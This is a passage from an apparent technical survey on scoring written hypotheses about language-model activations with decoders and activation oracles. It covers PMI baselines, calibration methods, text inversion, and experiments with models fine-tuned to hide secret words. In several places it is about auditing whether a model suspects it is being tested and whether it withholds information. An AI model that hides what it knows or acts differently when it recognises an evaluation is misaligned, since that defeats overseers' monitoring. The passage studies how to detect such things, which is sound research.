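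An auditor can check for this the same way as for overstated likelihood ratios. If the baseline is the average of $p(s \mid h, q)$ over a population of activations, then $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$ must average 1 over that population, so at most 0.7% of the activations can have a PMI of +5.0 or more. If clearly more than 0.7% do, the baseline is too low.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how large this distortion can be by having language models sort texts from eight datasets into categories whose names vary in length, such as types of bank enquiry. Dividing each name's probability by its probability for a meaningless input, which amounts to using PMI, reduced the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 15.4 and that of the larger Llama 3.1 70B from 56.5 to 24.1. (F1 combines the share of a category's items that the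 model finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) The 8B model had been choosing short names too often, and after the correction it chose long ones almost regardless of the text.

Their remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing by the baseline. If the baseline is averaged the same way, this amounts to dividing the PMI by the number of tokens. It raised the 8B model's F1 to 63.5, and its confidences matched its accuracy better than those of the other methods they compared. The method is hard to justify in theory, because a PMI per token is no longer a log likelihood ratio. It probably works because long names have noisier PMIs, which the division shrinks. In the recurring example, it changes the values to +0.20, +0.71 and +0.07, and B still ranks first.

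### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed nearly the same correction while working on a different problem. They gave GPT-3 prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new case, and found that its answers depended heavily on details of the prompt. Reordering four examples could move its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 was biased toward answers that were frequent in the prompt, that appeared near its end, or that were common words in general. When three positive examples came before a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. In a task with 14 equally frequent categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

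These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" a probability of 50% for such an input, but in one case GPT-3 gave it 61.8%.

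Their correction, contextual calibration, applies a matrix to the vector $\hat p$ of answer probabilities:

$$\hat q = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat p + b), \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat p_{\mathrm{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

Here $\hat p_{\mathrm{cf}}$ holds the probabilities for the content-free input, averaged over "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. The softmax function exponentiates each entry and rescales the results to sum to one. A diagonal matrix multiplies each entry by its own number, so entry $i$ of $W\hat p$ is $\hat p_i / \hat p_{\mathrm{cf},i}$. The softmax and the logarithm both preserve order, so ranking by $\hat q_i$ is the same as ranking by

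$$\log \hat p_i - \log \hat p_{\mathrm{cf},i}$$

which is PMI with the content-free input as the baseline. (Zhao and colleagues first rescale the probabilities over the list of answers, which shifts every entry of this difference by the same constant.)

The ranking is the same, but the confidences aren't usable as they stand. In the recurring example, the entries of $W\hat p$ are 1.5 for A, 80.5 for B and 0.9 for C. Exponentiating them gives B a confidence within one part in a trillion of 100%. Probability theory doesn't justify the exponential here, because the entries are ratios of probabilities, not log probabilities. Dividing each ratio by their total is more sensible and gives 2%, 97% and 1%. Zhao and colleagues only wanted to improve the model's choices. They compare their method to zeroing a weighing scale and state that this goal differs from statistical calibration. An auditor who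 sees the method called "calibrated" shouldn't expect 97% of the claims it scores at 97% to be true.

When there are two possible answers, the correction just moves the threshold between them. If GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A" and 70% for a real review, the corrected probability for the review is 59%, and any review that scores below 61.8% now counts as negative. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that several published corrections also just move the threshold, and differ only in where they put it. In nine of its test conditions the scores carried no information about the input, and in eight of those none of the corrections helped.

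### Averaging over real inputs

"N/A" isn't always free of content. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied tasks in which a model decides whether one text answers or implies another. If both texts are "N/A", they match perfectly, and the model leans towards "yes, it follows". Subtracting this biased baseline pushes every real case towards "no". Domain-context calibration, which instead uses random words from the task's own texts, also failed on such tasks.

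Zhou and colleagues use real inputs instead. They run the model on a batch of $M$ unlabelled cases and average the probability of each answer:

$$\hat p(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i, C)$$

where $C$ is the prompt around the case, and $x_i$ is the case itself. They then compare each case with this average. The method needs no extra runs of the model, because the batch consists of cases it has to process anyway, and it had the best average result on 13 classification tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes contextual, domain-context and batch calibration as one ratio with three estimates of the denominator. Of the three, the batch average is closest to what the PMI identity calls for, since a coherent baseline is an average over real evidence.

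Dividing a probability by its average is different from shifting the log probability by its mean, though Zhou and colleagues describe the correction both ways. Suppose a sentence scores -6.0 on one activation in a batch and -10.0 on nine others. The log of the average probability is -8.15, and the average log probability is -9.6. The sentence's PMI with the high-scoring activation is therefore +2.15 under the first baseline and +3.6 under the second. Only the average probability satisfies the coherence condition. The average log probability is lower whenever the scores vary, so it inflates the PMI of sentences whose scores vary a lot.

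Subtracting a batch baseline also removes any signal that is the same across the batch. If an auditor takes all the activations from a test suite, every one of them may represent the input as a likely test. "This is a test." might then score -6.0 on each activation, so the baseline would also be -6.0 and the PMI would be zero.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this by averaging log probabilities over about 100 labelled questions, chosen so that every answer is correct equally often. They compared this with the two older methods on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a set of yes/no reading questions and for the science part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

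| Model and questions | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, yes/no | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Instruction-tuned, yes/no | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Base model, MMLU science | 52.1% | -10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, MMLU science | 56.5% | -1.7 | -0.2 | -0.4 |

The base model, trained only to predict text, was heavily biased on the yes/no questions, so subtracting a baseline helped it a lot. The version trained to follow instructions had less bias to remove. On MMLU there was little to gain, and contextual calibration made the base model's results considerably worse because the content-free baseline was wrong.

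Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a baseline from one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. By this standard, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, but only 10% of transfers between models or between prompts did. An auditor who changes the oracle or rewords the question will probably need to measure the baselines again.

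### Results on multiple-choice questions

Holtzman and colleagues tested domain-conditional PMI on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3. It gave the best result, or tied for it, on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the size of the model. But the averages conceal large losses. Here are four of the results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, as percentages of correct answers:

| Question set | Raw probability | PMI | Log probability per token |
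|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 58.0 | 43.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 66.7 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 53.5 | 77.2 |

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the losses to how the question sets were made. In HellaSwag, an older language model wrote the wrong continuations, and many are odd even out of context. A sentence that is improbable in general is therefore more likely to be wrong, and PMI subtracts that clue. In ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water that evaporates and condenses, so a common phrase is more likely to be right. PMI helps when a sentence's baseline probability is unrelated to its truth, but hurts if the baseline is informative.

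Later tests on other models found much the same split. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared raw probability, PMI and two kinds of length normalization on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for 10 on the harder ARC-Challenge and for 8 on CommonsenseQA, but for none on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag. The standard therefore prescribes a method for each task: PMI for the three sets where the answers tend to contain unexpected words, division by the number of characters for five others, and no correction for two. Gu and colleagues could make these choices because they knew the right answers. For a new set of hypotheses about activations, nobody knows in advance whether PMI will be the best method, as it was on OpenBookQA, or not, as on HellaSwag.

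Subtracting a baseline can help or hurt performance on the same question set. On CommonsenseQA, PMI helped GPT-3, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's content-free correction lowered the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.7 to 34.7. The studies differ in model, prompt, metric and baseline. Holtzman and colleagues used the phrase "? the answer is:" as the baseline, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense averaged over five meaningless questions, one of them "Lorem ipsum".

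Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, tested the other side of the PMI identity by training models to predict text from right to left, which lets them compute the probability of a question given an answer. At eight billion parameters, the reversed model scored higher than an ordinary one on OpenBookQA (48.4% to 45.0%) and CommonsenseQA (45.0% to 39.2%), but lower on a combined ARC set (56.2% to 68.3%) and HellaSwag (49.2% to 71.6%). The ordinary model's scores were normalized for length, so this is not a clean test of PMI. Still, the gains and losses fall on much the same question sets as PMI's, which suggests that ignoring an answer's general probability has similar effects whichever side of the identity one computes.

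Recent evidence is less favourable to PMI on larger models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) tested which scoring methods give useful signals while a model is still in training, changing one setting at a time and counting how often each option won. PMI won 66% of the comparisons on how clearly scores rose above chance for models with two billion parameters, but 17% for three models with seven to nine billion. It also did worst on whether scores rise steadily during training, winning 18% of comparisons on the small models. Qian and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of characters, though they caution that three larger models are too few for firm conclusions about scale.

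Developers of stronger models often avoid the issue by listing the options in the prompt and scoring only the letter of the answer. Gu and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge this way, compared with 69.0% when they scored each answer's text separately. With an oracle, a similar gain could come from the list of hypotheses rather than the activation.

The choice of scoring method can affect results more than the differences an auditor wants to measure. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) scores options by PMI against a neutral prompt and reports that three scoring rules yielded the same option only 58% to 63% of the time.

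### The missing prior

PMI, contextual calibration and batch calibration are all meant to correct for the decoder's tendency to give certain answers regardless of the activation. None of them supplies the prior probability that the proposition is true. The baseline can't serve as that prior because it measures how often the decoder would answer with a particular string, and adding it back to the corrected score would only restore the raw score.

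If a PMI measured support for a proposition $T$ exactly, the auditor could multiply:

$$p(T \mid h) = p(T)\,e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$$

With the earlier base rate of 1%, the pooled PMI of A and B, +1.0, raises the probability of a suspected test to 2.7%. B's PMI of +5.0 would raise it to 148%, which is impossible. With a 1% prior, PMI can be at most 4.6 nats, so at least part of B's score must come from something other than support for the claim. An auditor can run this check on any hypothesis with a roughly known base rate.

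Contextual calibration sets the answers equal for a content-free input, which amounts to assuming that they are equally likely before the model reads anything. The figures of 2%, 97% and 1% for the three sentences would be correct posteriors only if exactly one sentence could be true and each had a prior probability of one third. For a yes/no question, the implied prior is 50%, which overstates the probability of suspicion when suspicion is rare, just as training on evenly balanced answers does. Batch calibration has a similar problem. If only 1% of the activations involve suspicion, an auditor who flags everything above the batch average will flag a large share of the ordinary ones.

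Equal priors are defensible for multiple-choice exams. Zhang and colleagues tried including the answer's own probability in their reversed scores, as Bayes' rule requires, and this made the results worse on most question sets. They suspect that models estimate this probability badly. They also point out that people write multiple-choice options to be reasonable text, so treating them as equally likely is probably fair. But auditors don't choose their hypotheses to be equally plausible. "The user wants help with code." is true of nearly every coding conversation, while a model may rarely suspect that it is being tested, and the auditor has to estimate how rarely from evidence outside the decoder.

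## Which baseline to use when the evidence is an activation

PMI compares a sentence's score with the score it would get without the evidence. When the evidence is text, a researcher can delete it or replace it with "N/A". How to leave out an activation is less clear, because an activation oracle had one at its placeholder in every training example, and a prompt without one is unfamiliar input. An auditor therefore has to choose a baseline, and the choice changes what a positive difference between the two scores means.

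### Seven possible baselines

| Baseline | What a positive difference indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | The sentence is more probable than with the prompt alone. | The oracle never trained on prompts without activations. |
| Zero vector | The sentence is more probable than with an empty placeholder. | Some oracles can't process a zero vector. |
| Random direction | The sentence is more probable than with an arbitrary vector. | Random vectors don't resemble real activations. |
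| Average activation | The sentence is more probable than at the centre of a population of activations. | The average may not resemble any real activation either. |
| Average probability over real activations | This activation supports the sentence more than activations in the population do on average. | It takes many runs, and the result depends on the population. |
| Activation from a matched prompt | Something that differs between the two prompts makes the sentence more probable. | The prompts may differ in more than the intended property. |
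| Reader of the input text | The decoder got something from the activation that the reader didn't get from the text. | The reader's scores have a different scale. |

For the first baseline, the auditor runs the oracle's usual prompt without injecting anything at the placeholder tokens. Injecting a zero vector is equivalent for some decoders. The oracle of Karvonen and colleagues divides each activation by its length before adding it, so a zero vector leads to dividing zero by zero. If the code avoids this error by adding a tiny constant to the length, the oracle adds nothing, which is the same as no injection. The decoder of Pan and colleagues overwrites the placeholder, so a zero vector erases content that the first baseline keeps.

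That content can affect the answer. Bai (2026), in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, trained an oracle with question marks as placeholders and asked it whether an interaction was an evaluation. One answer included the reasoning that the "structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". The layer number was in the oracle's prompt, not in the target model's conversation. Bai suspects that information leaked from the placeholder tokens, and did not see the problem in released oracles with broader training. A leak like this would raise the score of "This is a test." on every activation. Any baseline that uses the same prompt removes at least part of the effect, but a baseline with no injection may remove too much, because the placeholders can affect the answer more when no activation is injected.

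Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used the no-injection baseline for single words. Their method inserts an activation into a prompt that asks an ordinary language model to summarise a message. The model often writes more than the activation contains. If it writes that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, the activation may have supplied only "Mount Everest", and the rest may simply follow from those words. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

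$$r_i = p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, h, q) - p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, q)$$

The relevancy score is close to a token's contribution to PMI, but it subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. A token that rises from 50% to 60% gets a relevancy of 0.10, and one that rises from 0.01% to 1% gets only 0.0099. The corresponding differences in log probability are 0.18 and 4.6 nats. The relevancy score therefore favours tokens that were already common, whereas PMI favours rare ones. Chen and colleagues wanted a way to highlight the relevant words in a description, and the score works for that. It is less useful for comparing hypotheses, because the differences don't add up to a score for the whole sentence.

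A random direction at least gives the oracle a vector of the usual length. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 (one over the square root of 4,096) with any given direction, so it contains almost nothing of any particular concept. Real activations are not spread evenly across directions, and training does little to determine how an oracle responds to a vector so unlike them. For decoders that don't rescale activations, the vector's length matters too. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports injecting vectors for a model's internal features at six scales. Fewer features got accurate labels at all six scales from an untrained SelfIE reader than from a reader with a small trained adapter. With an untrained reader, a random vector could therefore get a different score just because its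 length is wrong.

The rescaling distorts the average activation, which looks like a more natural choice of baseline. Suppose that all activations have length 1 and that pairs of them have an average cosine similarity of 0.25. The average of many such vectors has a length of $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. The oracle rescales this average to length 1, so it receives what the activations have in common at twice the normal strength.

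The probability at the average activation also differs from the average of the probabilities. Suppose the oracle gives "This is a test." a probability of 1% on a tenth of the activations and 0.01% on the rest. The average probability is 0.11%. The average activation mostly lacks whatever distinguishes that tenth, so the oracle might give the sentence 0.01% there. A baseline computed at the average activation would then be 2.4 nats too low.

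The auditor gets the average probability by scoring the sentence on many real activations, with the question and layer fixed, and averaging the results. The PMI identity uses this baseline. Computing it takes one run per activation for each sentence, but the auditor can reuse the result for every later activation from the same population. The baseline is hardest to estimate for sentences that few activations make probable. If only one activation in 1,000 makes a sentence probable, 90% of samples of 100 activations will contain no such activation and give a baseline that is too low.

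A decoder could also learn this average. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses one decoder to read activations from several models, includes a control trained on randomly mismatched activations and answers. The activation doesn't help this control predict the answer, so at the optimum it gives each answer its average probability for the question. The paper uses the control to check the quality of generated answers, but a decoder trained this way could supply baselines for any number of sentences without further sampling.

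The last two baselines change with the activation under test. For a matched prompt, the auditor might run the target model on the same coding task with and without signs of a test, and take the activation at the same token both times. For the text reader, the auditor gives an ordinary language model the target model's input and asks it the same question. Because an activation depends only on that text and the target model's weights, the reader lacks only what the target model contributed, such as its knowledge, its conclusions and which information it kept. As with any two decoders, the auditor has to recalibrate the text reader and the activation decoder before comparing them.

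### Testing a baseline on real activations

An auditor can check a fixed baseline without knowing which hypotheses are true. Let $b(s)$ be the probability of the sentence under the chosen baseline, and let $\bar p(s)$ be its average probability over $N$ real activations. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{PMI}(s;h_i)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(s \mid h_i, q)}{b(s)} = \frac{\bar p(s)}{b(s)}$$

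If the baseline equals the average probability across activations, the average $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is 1. By the same argument as for calibrated likelihood ratios, at most one activation in $k$ can then have an $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$ of $k$ or more.

A baseline from a zero vector, a random direction or an empty placeholder can fail this test, because the oracle's training never linked its probabilities for those inputs to its probabilities for real activations. In the recurring example, "The assistant suspects a staged evaluation." has a baseline of -19.0 and a PMI of +5.0. Suppose the auditor got this baseline by injecting nothing, and the log of the sentence's average probability over 1,000 coding activations is -14.5. Then $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$ averages $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, over those activations instead of 1. The PMI was 4.5 nats too high, and the corrected value is +0.5. If the baseline for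 "This is a test." was accurate, that sentence keeps its PMI of +1.0 and now ranks first.

The log of the average is the baseline's error, so the auditor can correct the PMI by subtracting it. The result is exactly the PMI that the average probability would have given, so an auditor with enough activations to estimate the error well doesn't need an artificial baseline. With fewer activations, counting the large values is still a useful check.

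Passing the count doesn't prove that a baseline is right. A baseline that is too high makes large values rarer, so only the average can reveal it. An oracle that ignores its activations passes perfectly, because its $e^{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is always 1. The result, like calibration, applies only to the population the auditor sampled.

The test doesn't work for matched prompts, where the baseline is different for every pair. Suppose a sentence scores -6 or -8 with equal chance, regardless of the property under study. The four possible pairs have probability ratios of 1, 1, 7.4 and 0.14, which average 2.4 even though the property has no effect. It is safer to count the pairs in which the score rises. If the property makes no difference, that should be about half of them. In 20 pairs, chance alone would produce 15 or more rises only about 2% of the time.

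### Familiar associations

Even a baseline that passes the test does not remove influences specific to the activation, some of which are unrelated to what the target model represents.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, studied one such influence. They gave a model a short text that mentioned, for example, a purple broccoli, and took the activation at the word "broccoli". They then used Patchscopes to insert that activation into a question asking the same model whether the thing was green or purple. For items with a strongly preferred colour, familiar associations often overrode the text. The four models gave the colour in the text only 23% to 48% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. On average, Gong and colleagues measured a 19% drop in faithfulness compared with items for which the model had no clear preference.

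An average over many activations can't correct for this, because the link between broccoli and green appears only when the activation is about broccoli. The following invented scores show the difference:

| Answer | Purple broccoli | Log of average probability | Bare word "broccoli" | PMI with average | PMI with bare word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | -0.5 | -2.5 | -0.2 | +2.0 | -0.3 |
| "purple" | -2.5 | -3.5 | -4.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

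"Green" still scores highest when the baseline is the average activation. Using the bare word's activation as the baseline instead makes "purple" score highest, because that activation has the same association with green but lacks the information about purple.

Gong and colleagues' correction works in this way. They run the question a second time with the actual word in place of the placeholder, and rank each possible next token $y$ by

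$$\log p(y \mid h, q) + \alpha\,\bigl[\log p(y \mid h, q) - \log p(y \mid \text{word}, q)\bigr]$$

The expression in brackets is a PMI with the bare word as the baseline, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The more stable version of the method raised the share of correct colours to between 49% and 73%. But the correct answer in all of these test cases was the less familiar colour, which would help any method that penalises familiar answers. The results don't show how often the correction would change the answer for an ordinary green broccoli from green to purple.

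### Text inversion

A baseline also leaves in everything the activation reveals about the input text. Suppose that a decoder works purely by text inversion, so it recovers the text and then answers from that. Its probability for a sentence is

$$p(s \mid h, q) = \sum_x p(x \mid h)\,p(s \mid x, q)$$

where $x$ runs over the texts that could have produced the activation. The second factor contains only the decoder's own judgement of each text, so a message that looks staged can give "This is a test." a high PMI whether or not the target model drew that conclusion.

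As noted earlier, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama with the input text matched the average accuracy of a LatentQA-trained decoder, which read the activations at all token positions. They also tested whether text recovered from the activations would be enough. An inverter, which is a model trained to reproduce text from activations, reconstructed the input, and the ordinary Llama answered from the reconstruction. These are the percentages of correct answers on six sets of factual questions that other researchers had used to evaluate decoders:

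| Question | Decoder with activations | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| The country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| An athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| An athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| The company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| A star's constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |

The decoder did better only on the two sets about athletes. Even that lead may not come from the activations, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the ordinary Llama tends to write longer answers. These question sets therefore can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the text, though they do show that the target model still retained the text at layer 15, where the inverter took its activations.

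Text inversion is much more accurate with activations from all positions than with only the last one. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and reconstructed texts with BLEU, on which 100 is a perfect match. The score was 95 with activations from all positions. With only the last activation, it was 6 for an inverter built from Llama and 13 for one built from T5, an older model. Reconstructions from the last activation mostly preserved the structure of the text and lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became a phrase about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

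But partial inversion can be enough to answer questions. When Li and colleagues gave the T5 reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, it answered 31% of the questions correctly on average across the six sets. Patchscopes, which used one activation from the same layer, answered about 10% correctly.

More recent work recovers much more from one activation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained an inverter to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. They then trained it further, rewarding reconstructions from which another model could answer questions about the original. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, answering from the reconstructed text scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA decoder. One model both supplied the training rewards and judged the final answers, which may have inflated the result. In 28% of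 the reconstructions, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. Still, an auditor can't rule out text inversion just by giving the oracle a single activation.

### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

A decoder can also add facts that the target model doesn't have, as it did with the favourite foods of invented people. In another test, Li and colleagues taught the biographies only to the target models and then asked the decoders about each person. There were three versions:

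- In the original version, the details fit the names, so a man called Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same names have randomly reassigned details.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the details are both made up, so neither gives a clue to the other.

The LatentQA decoder named the right country for 72% of the people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. Li and colleagues then took activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled biographies and found that 94% of the decoder's answers matched the original biographies. The decoder had inferred the country from the name, and its answers didn't reflect what the target model had learned.

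This result doesn't prove that the decoder missed information in the activations. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target models had learned many of the biographies, but a model can store a fact in its weights without writing it into the activations for "My name is" followed by the name. In a larger fantasy version with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe scored between 18% and 38%, so the activations contained only weak signs of the answers. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues also recovered some such biographies. The safest conclusion is that when the activation gives little information about the answer, a decoder may substitute its own best guess, which can have a high PMI because it depends on the name.

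Censored topics raise the same problem. In the study that found about half of an oracle's free-text answers too generic to check, researchers also asked an oracle for Qwen3-32B whether the model was hiding information about three topics that Chinese models avoid: Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle always distinguished these topics from harmless ones, but it was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-32B, so it had the same background knowledge. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well on most prompts, and on two of the three topics it gave more detail about what the model was leaving out.

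The researchers then ran the oracle without any activations, and it revealed censored facts more readily than before. They suggest that training it to answer questions had partly undone the model's censorship. A no-injection baseline would correct for this when the question names the topic, because the oracle would give the same facts with or without the activation. The baseline would not help if the auditor asked a general question, such as what the model is hiding, because the oracle would then need the activation to identify the topic but could supply the facts from its own knowledge.

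Bai found a related problem with predictions about upcoming stories. Given the target model's activations, an ordinary model that had never trained on activations answered 20.1% of the questions correctly, and a trained oracle answered 27.3%. A model that read the story prompt directly answered 44.3% correctly without any extra training. Most of the oracle's accuracy was therefore available without learning to read activations, and the prompt was a better source than the activations.

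### Tests that hold the text fixed

The study of censored topics also included tests in which the oracle couldn't get the answer from nearby text. In one, Qwen3-32B received a maths problem that was either complete or missing a necessary number. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning in both conditions, so the oracle was applied to the same words whether or not the number was missing. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

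This is a matched-prompt baseline. An auditor who saw only the incomplete problems could have been misled by how often the oracle reported missing information. Comparing these with the complete problems shows that the oracle's reports barely depended on whether information was missing.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to change its approach partway through a problem. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 solutions so that the model changed course for a new reason. Whenever the oracle correctly named the new reason, it repeated a keyword from the text just before the activation.

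Oracles did better in a few settings. When choosing among four types of change in reasoning, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the same positions. But there were only 15 questions, so the oracle got about three more right. The oracle also predicted neighbouring words better than the text-only model did, especially preceding words, where its F1 was 45% compared with 19.5%. This is good evidence that the oracle used the activations, but recovering words is what text inversion does.

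The clearest evidence came from steering, in which researchers add a vector for a concept to the target model's activations. They used a vector for pirates, at a strength that barely changed the model's output. The oracle detected the steering, but a language model that read the output did not. Steering changes the activation without changing the input, so text inversion can't explain the result. However, an added concept vector may be much easier to read than a conclusion the model reached on its own.

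### Which baseline suits which claim

None of these studies compares baselines for scoring written hypotheses about activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest, with controls that remove the activation, add random inputs or mismatch the training pairs. However, it measures the quality of generated answers, not the scores of fixed sentences, and does not test a zero vector, an average activation or an average probability. In its experiments, a fine-tuned decoder without activations kept much of its skill at classification questions but did much worse at recovering facts and summarising. An auditor should therefore compute the baseline with the same fine-tuned decoder, since an untrained copy would miss what the decoder learned from the questions alone. Otherwise, the choice of baseline has to be based on the mathematics and this indirect evidence.

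For claims about the input, the average probability over real activations is the best general choice of baseline. It has a clear meaning, passes the averaging test by construction and makes the scores of different sentences more comparable. Text inversion is acceptable here because the purpose is to recover the text. A matched baseline is better when a familiar association could determine the answer, as in the broccoli example.

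Claims about what the model represents need two baselines, a matched prompt and a reader that sees only the text. The matched prompt tests whether the score follows the property. If it does, the score might still be following words that differ between the two prompts, so the auditor also has to check whether a reader of the same text does equally well. If the reader does, the oracle gives no evidence of the representation beyond the text, though the target model may still have it. Researchers can separate what the model represents from what the text reveals more cleanly by steering the model, or by training it to hold a secret that appears nowhere in its input.

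For claims about causes, no baseline can replace changing the prompt and running the model again. In one such test, researchers used questions on which Qwen3-32B normally chose one answer but switched to the other when the user hinted at a preference, so they knew the hint had changed its choice. They then asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer. Even with activations from the whole response, the oracle's AUROC was 0.60, which is hard to distinguish from chance with only ten prompts in each condition.

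## Experiments in which the right answer is known

To test whether a decoder's confidence is calibrated, researchers need many activations with known right answers. Torrielli and colleagues got them by using models with a planted secret. They describe their work as the first study of confidence in activation oracles. It is the best evidence that decoder scores can be informative, though the conditions were very favourable.

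### Twenty secret words

Each target model had twenty fine-tuned copies, each with its own secret word, such as "moon" or "rock". A copy chats normally and gives hints about its word, but it was trained never to name it. For each sample, the researchers gave a copy one of 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and took the activations at the last ten tokens from a single layer. They then gave an oracle these activations and one of three questions, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Twenty words, 100 prompts and three questions give 6,000 samples. The researchers ran every confidence method on all of them, with oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

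This design rules out two of the problems with baselines. The prompt never contains the secret word, so an oracle that only recovers the prompt's text can't find the word. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all twenty words, so the oracle couldn't be right more than one time in twenty.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence:

- Answer probability: the oracle writes freely, and the confidence is the joint probability of the tokens in its answer word.
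- Agreement: the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of the most common answer.
- Written number: the oracle answers, then rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
- Confidence labels: the researchers score five labels from "very low" to "very high" as possible replies, and use the probability of "very high".
- Forced choice: they score the 20 candidate words as a fixed list.

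These are the ranges over the four oracles:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Forced choice had the highest accuracy and AUROC on every oracle. AUROC here measures how well each method separates its own right and wrong answers, so the methods aren't compared on the same mistakes. If an auditor keeps only the more confident half of forced choice's answers, at least nine in ten are correct. The ranking doesn't depend much on which words the researchers picked. When they resampled the words, prompts and questions 1,000 times, forced choice had a higher AUROC than answer probability in at least 98% of the resamples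 on each oracle.

Forced choice did not have the lowest calibration error on any of the four oracles, but a low calibration error alone can mislead. On Gemma-2-9B, answer probability had an ECE of 0.04, against 0.09 for forced choice, but answer probability's AUROC was only 0.67. Ferrer and Ramos's check divides a method's NLL by that of a constant forecast. For answer probability, this ratio was 0.96 on Gemma-2-9B, barely better than reporting 22% every time, and 1.08 on Qwen3-8B, worse than a constant forecast. For forced choice, it was between 0.44 and 0.53 on the four oracles.

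The written confidence numbers were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. The probabilities of the five labels did help on all four oracles, even though "very high" was almost always the most probable label. The useful information was in how much probability the other labels got, which an auditor can't see from the oracle's text alone.

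### Why forced choice finds more words

Wrong free answers named none of the twenty candidates in 98–100% of cases. Usually, a generic string such as "secret" had received more probability than any candidate. On the same samples, forced choice identified the secret word 32–48% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

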